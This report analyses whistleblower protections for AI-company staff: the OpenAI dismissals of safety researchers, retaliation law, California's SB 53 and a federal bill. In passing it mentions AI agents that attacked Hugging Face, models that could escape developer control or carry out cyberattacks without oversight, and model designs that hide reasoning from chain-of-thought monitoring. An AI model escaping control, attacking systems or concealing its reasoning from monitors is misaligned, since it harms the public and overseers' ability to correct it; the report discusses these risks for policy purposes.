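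Much less is known about contracts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All four say they forbid retaliation, but employees can't tell from this what they will have to sign when they leave. LawAI notes that American companies can still use broad non-disclosure agreements in most places, although some AI statutes now restrict terms that stop employees from speaking out. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. People considering a job at one of these companies can at least ask to see the exit papers before accepting.

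## What happens to employees who speak?

A company can dismiss an employee who breaks its confidentiality rules instead of suing her. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024 and again in October 2026. Both times, it said they had mishandled information, and researchers replied that it was punishing them for their views on safety. The public evidence does not settle either dispute.

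### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In April 2024, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation. It was not clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his own version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises it sympathetically:

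1. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo saying that OpenAI's cybersecurity was very poor, and the company did not respond.
2. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board.
3. OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so.
4. It then looked for grounds to dismiss him, and chose a document he had shared outside the company.
5. Someone at OpenAI told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo.

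Aschenbrenner described the document to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said it contained ideas about future safety and security measures, and that he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. In July, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

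Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he criticised its security but disagree about why he lost his job. Later reports that other employees had complained about security for years make his criticism more credible, but they are weak evidence of the company's motive, since an employee can be right about security and still leak a document. The fifth step would be strong evidence of retaliation, but it rests on his word. Office politics may also have played a part. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner did not appear to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

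### The leak inquiry of September 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had helped write a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets people monitor what a model is doing. By the summer of 2026, some AI workers were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of The Wall Street Journal's 23 October account, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member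 and a senior executive.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' records. Korbak and Balesni therefore both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt, an outsider.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, at the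 start of October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information anything confidential.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied the next day. According to Financial Express, the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was.

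### Claim by claim

The table draws on the letter, OpenAI's statements and reports by Hindustan Times, KJZZ and the Associated Press (2026).

| Issue | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What is documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own work | It suspected them of leaking to an outside researcher; it has published no finding about the article's source | The article appeared, and OpenAI then investigated | Who the source was |
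| Korbak's contact with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI told him only that he had used "unsanctioned channels" | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | OpenAI had appointed him to the work with METR | What he wrote, and which rule it broke |
| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt | OpenAI authorised it, and he removed company secrets from the proposal first | He broke clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni had circulated Greenblatt's proposal inside OpenAI | What the authorisation covered |
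| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported this within minutes | The access itself was not the problem | Both sides accept that she had access | What OpenAI objected to instead |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason | Some of the three used them | What the messages said |
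| The motive | The stated reasons were a pretext | The dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns | All three had argued publicly for more caution | How the decision-makers reached their decision |

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the company did not mind the access. Both statements could be true if OpenAI thought she had misused what she read, but it has not said so publicly.

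Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed for each person, although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same moment. We should expect different reasons if the three had broken different rules. But the timing suggests that OpenAI made a single decision about them, and the company has not explained what connected Wang's email access with the other two men's messages.

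Some evidence favours OpenAI. The secret it was trying to protect was real by the industry's standards, since Anthropic told its own staff not to share model architectures when it gave METR "employee-like access" in October. OpenAI had also tolerated much dissent. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and it plainly did not dismiss them all. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. However, a company can tolerate hundreds of signatures and still object to the few who organise the dissent or involve outsiders.

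OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere, so the statement is weak evidence about the company's motive.

The firings may have resulted from a mistake rather than from retaliation or serious misconduct. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Security staff under great pressure may have found deleted messages and assumed the worst.

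### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

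The answers to these questions would fill several of the gaps in the table, but a company is not required to answer a letter from individual members. By early December, no reply from OpenAI, lawsuit by the researchers, or independent finding had become public.

The members called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is debatable under Near and Miceli's definition. The researchers' public account describes proposals and disagreements about a legal design choice. That is closer to dissent than to an allegation of wrongdoing, and the difference matters a great deal in court.

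### How an employee proves retaliation

Suppose the biologist who discovered the skipped weapons test reports it to California's attorney general. Two weeks later, her company dismisses her for having emailed a work file to her home address. To win a retaliation case, she would generally have to establish four things:

1. She made a report that the law protects. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports of a breach of any federal, state or local law, whether an employee makes them to a government agency or inside the company.
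2. Her employer punished her. A dismissal is easy to show. It is harder to show that a manager stopped giving her interesting work as a punishment.
3. Her report helped to cause the punishment. Managers seldom write this down, so she would probably rely on indirect evidence, such as the two-week interval, a manager's remark, or colleagues who emailed files home and kept their jobs.
4. The company's stated reason does not fully explain its decision. She might show that the reason is false, that it changed over time, or that the company ignored the same conduct in others.

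Courts differ in how they divide the burden of proof. Under the US Supreme Court's approach in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the employee presents an initial case, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. California's rule is more favorable to whistleblowers. The employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

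The biologist has a fairly good case under California's rule, because state law requires her company to follow its published policy, which required the test. The OpenAI researchers could fail at the first step even if the company did dismiss them for speaking. Balesni's proposal asked companies to avoid a design that no law forbids, and METR is not a government agency. Aschenbrenner's memo stayed inside the company, but poor security is not necessarily illegal. Some newer AI statutes also protect certain reports of danger, which might help people in their position.

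Wilson and colleagues mention that whistleblower laws typically also protect people whose employers wrongly believe they are whistleblowers. This would help an employee whose managers mistakenly thought she had gone to the attorney general, but probably not one they wrongly suspected of leaking to a news site, because section 1102.5 does not cover reports to the press.

### Why an alleged breach of confidentiality makes this harder

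An alleged leak gives the employer a lawful reason for dismissal that is difficult to disprove. Most people who work with confidential information have at some point broken a rule about it, for example by discussing work on an unapproved app. A company that wants to dismiss a critic can therefore search her records until it finds a violation. But an employee who did leak a secret can also claim that the company is punishing her for her views.

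The usual statistical clue is also misleading here. In an invented example, a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 300 have criticised its approach to safety. If it dismissed three people at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 0.1%. A judge who knew only this would suspect retaliation. But suppose the company is looking for someone who leaked to an outside safety researcher, so it investigates only the 40 employees who regularly talk to such people, and 30 of those are critics. The chance that three random dismissals would all fall on critics is then

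(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 41%

An honest leak inquiry will therefore tend to implicate safety advocates, because they are the people who talk to outsiders about safety. To detect retaliation, a court would have to compare employees within the group of 40. In OpenAI's case, it could ask about the other people the investigators called in. The researchers' claim would be much stronger if some of those people had also sent disappearing messages to outsiders, had never criticised the company, and had kept their jobs.

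The messages may be gone. If Korbak and Balesni wrote nothing improper, deleting their chats removed the best evidence of that. If nobody kept copies, OpenAI cannot use the messages as evidence either. A judge can penalise someone for destroying evidence, but usually only if they had reason to expect a lawsuit at the time.

Secrecy also gives a company an excuse to be vague. OpenAI can reasonably say that describing a leaked secret in public would spread it further, but this does not explain why it could not tell the researchers, who already knew the secrets. In an X post quoted by KJZZ, Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing. The reason may be legal, since anything a company writes about a dismissal can become evidence against it. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may have learned this from Aschenbrenner's case, in which telling him the reason made the company look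 worse.

### Quieter costs

An employee who loses her job may also lose equity she had expected to keep. Many of the other harms never appear in a court judgment.

Speaking out can also damage an employee's reputation. Many American employers will confirm only a former employee's job title and dates, so managers in a small field tend to call people they know. Wang wrote that OpenAI staff were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit her and her colleagues. One concerned a shared board-level memo, which, according to Korbak and colleagues, nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. They could hardly answer an accusation they knew only from gossip. OpenAI's public statement about a breach of trust is also a very bad reference, because any other frontier AI company would want to be sure that a new researcher could keep secrets.

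Few companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher who falls out with two of them has lost a large share of her potential employers. Well-known researchers have other options, and METR has since hired Greenblatt despite OpenAI's suspicions. But non-profits can seldom match a frontier company's pay, and researchers who move to a non-profit usually lose the access that let them see dangers early. A contractor who rates a model's answers has fewer alternatives, and nobody is likely to write about his dismissal.

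Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Holders of the H-1B visa, which American technology companies often use to hire specialists, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Legal remedies take far longer. Wilson and colleagues cite the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, in which the federal investigation took nearly four years. An AI researcher with a strong case could spend almost all of a similar investigation abroad. That risk may deter her from speaking even if her manager never threatens her.

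There is little systematic evidence on how often AI employees suffer these harms. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works at the company where they raised concerns. Another won their legal case but cannot find work. These six became well known, so they are a poor guide to what happens to other whistleblowers. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers from various industries and found harm to career prospects in 43–57% of cases.

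Anonymity is one way to avoid such harm. AIWI counted 16 cases in the year or so up to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri's case studies reported anonymously. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to appear in case studies.

### What AI staff say about their fears

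Dismissals also affect the employees who remain. In the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted, Korbak said that his former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible, because employees who don't know why a colleague was dismissed can't tell which conduct to avoid. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening, which would limit what OpenAI's promised embedded evaluators could learn.

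Surveys could show how widespread this fear is, but the existing evidence is thin. Wilson and colleagues drew on an anonymous survey of AI employees by the organisation behind the Third Opinion service. They concluded that employees either did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation for using them. Their 2025 paper supports this with a few quotations and leaves the numbers for a later publication. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* uses the same quotation to support a similar point about distrust, so the two documents are citing one employee.

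AIWI developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University and invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The university's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions.

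Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering the survey. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by recruiting through particular routes, asking trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and removing inconsistent responses. It also says it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey, although it promises on the same page not to collect any. AIWI may only mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but an employee who fears her employer would probably notice the contradiction.

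The harder problem is that employees choose whether to take part. Those with a grievance have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, which would make employees seem more afraid than they are. The most frightened may not respond at all, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect is larger. A company could reduce the problem by letting an independent body survey a random sample of its staff. AIWI had not published any results by early December 2026.

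## Whom does American law protect, and for saying what?

In the United States, whether the law protects whistleblowers depends on which state they work in, what they report and whom they tell. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy and airlines among them. Congress has not yet passed one for AI, so staff at frontier AI companies rely mostly on the law of California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, according to LawAI.

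An example shows what that law protects. A safety engineer at a large frontier AI company in San Francisco tests whether new models can escape the company's controls and attack other computer systems. She finds that the company is using a new model to work on the company's code, with hundreds of agents running at once, and that nobody ran her team's test first. The company has broken no law. In its published safety framework, it promises this test only before a public release. It has told the public nothing false, and the model has done no harm so far. She thinks the company should stop the agents until her team has run the test.

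### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they may report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or to a public body holding an inquiry. The state's attorney general also runs a hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency.

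The engineer could easily reach one of these recipients, but she has no breach of law to report, so Section 1102.5 does not protect her. If her manager dismissed her for complaining, she would have to find another law to sue under.

Suppose a colleague misreads an ambiguous sentence in the framework and reasonably concludes that it also required the test before internal use. Section 1102.5 would probably protect him, because he had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The engineer, who read the framework more carefully, has no such protection.

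The company's public statements can also affect whether the law protects the engineer. If the company had announced that it tests every model before anyone uses it, the engineer could report the announcement itself, because California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### What SB 53 adds

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers also have annual revenue of over $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. That count is probably out of date, because companies have trained several generations of models since.

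SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, it protects "covered" employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters more for the engineer because it does not require anyone to have broken a law.

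She must first show that she is a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Since her job is to test whether models can escape, she almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who noticed the missing test while looking for something else might not. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only the safety staff who specialise in catastrophic risk. A court may have to choose between these readings, but employees must decide whether to speak before it does.

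*California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes an employer's duty to notify employees of their rights. An engineer who has received such a notice has some evidence that her employer believes the law covers her.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The engineer must also have reason to fear a very large disaster. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

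1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's test concerns the last two. It is less clear whether a failure could be large enough. Escaped agents might well kill more than 50 people if they disabled a hospital network, but would not if they only stole computing time.

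The threshold depends on the size of the possible accident, not the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, and it may qualify if 1% counts as a material risk. A near-certain incident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else does not qualify, even though it means about 40 expected deaths. An engineer is unlikely to know whether the risk that worries her meets the threshold.

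Her main difficulty is that she needs reasonable cause to believe the model is dangerous, and a skipped test shows only that nobody knows whether it is. If the previous model nearly failed the same test and the new one is much better at hacking, she has a fairly good argument. If the previous model came nowhere near failing, her company could say she was guessing. The engineer whose company tests least may therefore have the weakest legal position, because she has no results to cite.

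### Whom she may tell, and what they can do

Section 1107.1 allows a covered employee to tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports there. An employee can still report a breach of the law to that office under section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency.

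The attorney general can sue a company that breaks SB 53. If the company has broken no law, he has no clear mandate to intervene, so an engineer may have a legal right to warn him when he can do little in response. He could still question the company or keep the engineer's account in case something goes wrong. From 2027 he must also produce an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about what covered employees have told his office. This will give outsiders their first official evidence of how often AI staff use the law. But if he receives only two or three reports a year, he can say very little about them without revealing who made them.

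### Reporting anonymously inside the company

A large frontier developer must also provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform its directors of the reports and its responses every quarter. This improves on a policy that lets compliance staff decide whether the board hears of a concern. But the engineer's model is already running, and the directors might not learn of her report for nearly three months.

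An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose the engineer sincerely thinks the agents could cause a disaster, and her managers identify her and dismiss her for reporting it. If a judge finds that she had too little evidence, she has no claim under that section, even though she used the process properly. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid managers to try to identify her, and they will have few people to consider if only the safety team may use the process.

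### If the company dismisses her

An employee who sues under the California Legislature's *SB 53* benefits from the same burden of proof as California's other whistleblowers. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and an employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees.

A 2023 amendment, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB497* (2023), also strengthened Section 1102.5. CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) explains that courts must now presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activities. The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove her case as before. A company could easily offer such a reason if it can point to an unapproved messaging app.

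California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company could therefore be fined a hundred times more for omitting something from a safety report than for punishing the employee who noticed the omission. Damages in a private lawsuit are a better deterrent, but only if the employee can afford to sue and is willing to spend years on the case.

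### Where California's protection ends

If the engineer were a contractor, neither section would protect her, because the Labor Code's whistleblower rules cover only employees. AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for a single company on a long contract could argue that he is an employee, but a court would have to accept that argument before it considered the retaliation. According to LawAI, an earlier version of the bill protected contractors but set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators later halved that number and removed the protection for contractors.

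Neither section would protect her if she gave the agents' records to a newspaper or posted them online, even if the danger were imminent.

An employee who feared a smaller disaster would be protected only if the company had also broken a law. The type of harm matters as well. In LawAI's example, written about the earlier draft, a company's tests show that its model gives extremely effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The advice could help to kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the final act's list either. The list also omits cyberattacks directed by a criminal, however large, though the act would protect an employee who warned that the model could carry out the same attack without human oversight.

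The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictive this is. As far as anyone knows, the attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If an OpenAI employee had predicted in June exactly what the agents would do, she would still have had to argue that they might do something much worse in order to be protected.

Many safety disputes are even further from the threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, SB 53 offers little protection to someone whose concern is a product's effect on children.

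### New York and Illinois

The engineer might be better protected in New York. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, seems to leave whistleblowers to the state's general employment law, which is broader than California's. According to LawAI, that employment law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is significant harm to one person.

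In Illinois, the general whistleblower statute again matters more to her than SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. The general statute protects any employee who reports in the good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of law-breaking and name New York as the only exception, but Illinois appears to be another.

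If a company dismisses two engineers, one in San Francisco and one in New York, for making the same complaint about the same model, the New York engineer may therefore have a good claim when the other does not. Both would have to explain why an untested model is a specific danger, but the New York engineer would not have to estimate the likely casualties.

### The federal bill

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply one standard across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) identifies Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the main sponsor of the House version.

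The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the size of the company. They would be protected when they report either of two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability.** This is any lapse in security that could potentially allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise.
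- **An AI violation.** This is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

They need only reasonably believe that they are reporting one of these. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the U.S. Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the matter.

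The engineer has no federal violation to report, but she might have a case that the company is failing to respond to a danger. She would strengthen it by first telling her manager in writing what an untested model could do. If he then let the agents keep running, she could describe both the danger and the company's failure to respond, without having to show that 50 people might die.

| Change to the example | Protected in California now? | Protected if the federal bill passes? |
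|---|---|---|
| No change | Only with good reason to fear a catastrophe | Only with good reason to see a specific danger |
| The published framework required the test | Yes | Only if there is also a specific danger, since the framework is not federal law |
| She is a contractor | No | On the same terms as an employee |
| She tells a member of Congress | Doubtful | Yes, if her subject qualifies |
| She tells a newspaper | No | No |
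| She fears a dozen deaths | Only if the company broke a law | Yes, if the danger is specific |
| She reports that outsiders could steal the model | Only with a breach of law or good reason to fear a catastrophe | Yes |
| She is an unpaid outside tester | No | No |

Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. Its procedure comes from the law that protects airline workers, which gives employees 90 days to complain and sets a burden of proof much like California's.

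If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she may take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. This option is valuable because federal retaliation investigations can last for years. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years for a claim. That is misleading because the six-year limit applies only to the lawsuit, and a second limit of three years runs from when she learned the important facts. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline for the complaint that has to come first.

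An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, the doubled pay alone would come to $900,000.

No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into private arbitration before she used them. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 would not defeat her claim. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", which could be a problem if she hands over documents. Federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected law-breaking, so a company might argue that she acted unlawfully by disclosing secrets about a danger that broke no law. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to everything the bill allows people to report.

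### Why it is not yet law

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent. A single senator can block this quick procedure, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The attempt evidently failed, since The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

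It is unclear whether the objection to Grassley's bill came from his own party. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from passing quickly that month. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Warner. Neither account identifies who objected to Grassley's bill, and KUNC found senators from both parties objecting to bills that week.

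In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, gave the bill a second route into law by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The original bill already covers contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a push to add chip export controls to the defence bill but do not mention whistleblowers.

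If neither route succeeds before the present Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill. Democrats, who made up half of the original Senate sponsors, will then control both chambers. That may help, though a president who calls for no restraints on the industry could still veto the bill.

### Could federal law remove state protection?

Congress could also make the engineer's position worse. Several proposals would pre-empt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It contained whistleblower protections, but for three years it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena,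 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in one called the FRONTIER Act.

Section 1102.5 would probably survive pre-emption because it applies to every industry. It also covers breaches of federal law, so it would still protect employees who reported violations if Congress replaced SB 53's duties with similar federal ones. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law is more vulnerable because it applies only to companies that train frontier models, although its place in the Labor Code might persuade a court to treat it as ordinary employment law. If a court struck it down and Congress had not replaced it, the engineer would have only the protection she had before SB 53.

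An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 is a lesser threat. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) explains that it told federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that they consider onerous. The order does not repeal those laws, and an agency challenging one would still have to persuade a court.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have overridden SB 53 and other state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team then promised to revise the language on pre-emption.

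Since then the proposals have become less threatening. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. California could then keep its whistleblower rules if they were at least as strict.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the act defines covered employees too narrowly, sets an unprecedented threshold, and lacks a proper set of remedies. The first two criticisms are fair. The third is overstated, because the act allows injunctions and lawyers' fees and relies on the Labor Code for much of the rest.

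SB 53's defenders can rightly reply that, on average, staff who assess catastrophic risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports. But other staff sometimes notice a problem first. For example, an engineer repairing a crashed server may discover what the agents on it were doing.

A better defence of the narrow bill is that it passed. LawAI thinks its drafters clearly meant to minimise controversy, and notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious California bill that the governor vetoed, approved of it. The broader federal bill had been in Congress for more than 18 months by December 2026 and had not become law. Legislators can also widen an existing law later, and the attorney general's reports may show them where it is too narrow.

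### Does broad protection invite leaks?

The opposite worry is that a broad law would help employees carry secrets to rivals or publish dangerous details. This is a strong objection to protecting every disclosure about a frontier model, but a much weaker one to S. 1792, which lets people report a broad range of concerns but is fairly strict about whom they may tell. The bill would not protect an engineer who sent model weights to a competitor or a newspaper.

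However, the bill's recipients include all 535 voting members of Congress, and few of their offices are equipped to store the secrets of an advanced model. LawAI proposes a designated government office or hotline, run by an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI information. Making it the only protected route would reduce the risk of leaks most, but employees would have no protected alternative if that office ignored them. A reasonable compromise would be to let employees tell any of the bill's recipients that a danger exists, but require them to send technical files only to the secure office. For example, an engineer could report that a test was skipped without sending the model itself.

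Employers may also worry that a poor performer could report a trivial security lapse to make himself hard to dismiss. The federal bill defines a vulnerability broadly enough to make this possible. The company could still dismiss him for poor work if it had kept good records, but some managers would no doubt keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit, which is a drawback of the bill.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" limits what people may report. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. This should ease the fear that the bill would protect only people who foresee mass death. But the bill may still not protect people who report uncertain risks, because a risk of any size can be too vague to count as specific.

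### Better drafting

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bill but want Congress to close three gaps. One is that companies should be punished for imposing agreements that silence staff, even if the companies never try to enforce them. They cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that found unenforceable agreements still deter people because employees don't know they are unenforceable. SB 53 is narrower than the federal bill but already goes further towards this, since it forbids a developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report.

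They would also protect outside testers whom the company does not pay. An academic who finds a serious flaw can lose access to the model, and the federal bill gives him no remedy because the company does not employ him. A company must be able to suspend an account that someone is abusing, so a court would have to decide whether it cut him off for misusing the model or for reporting the flaw.

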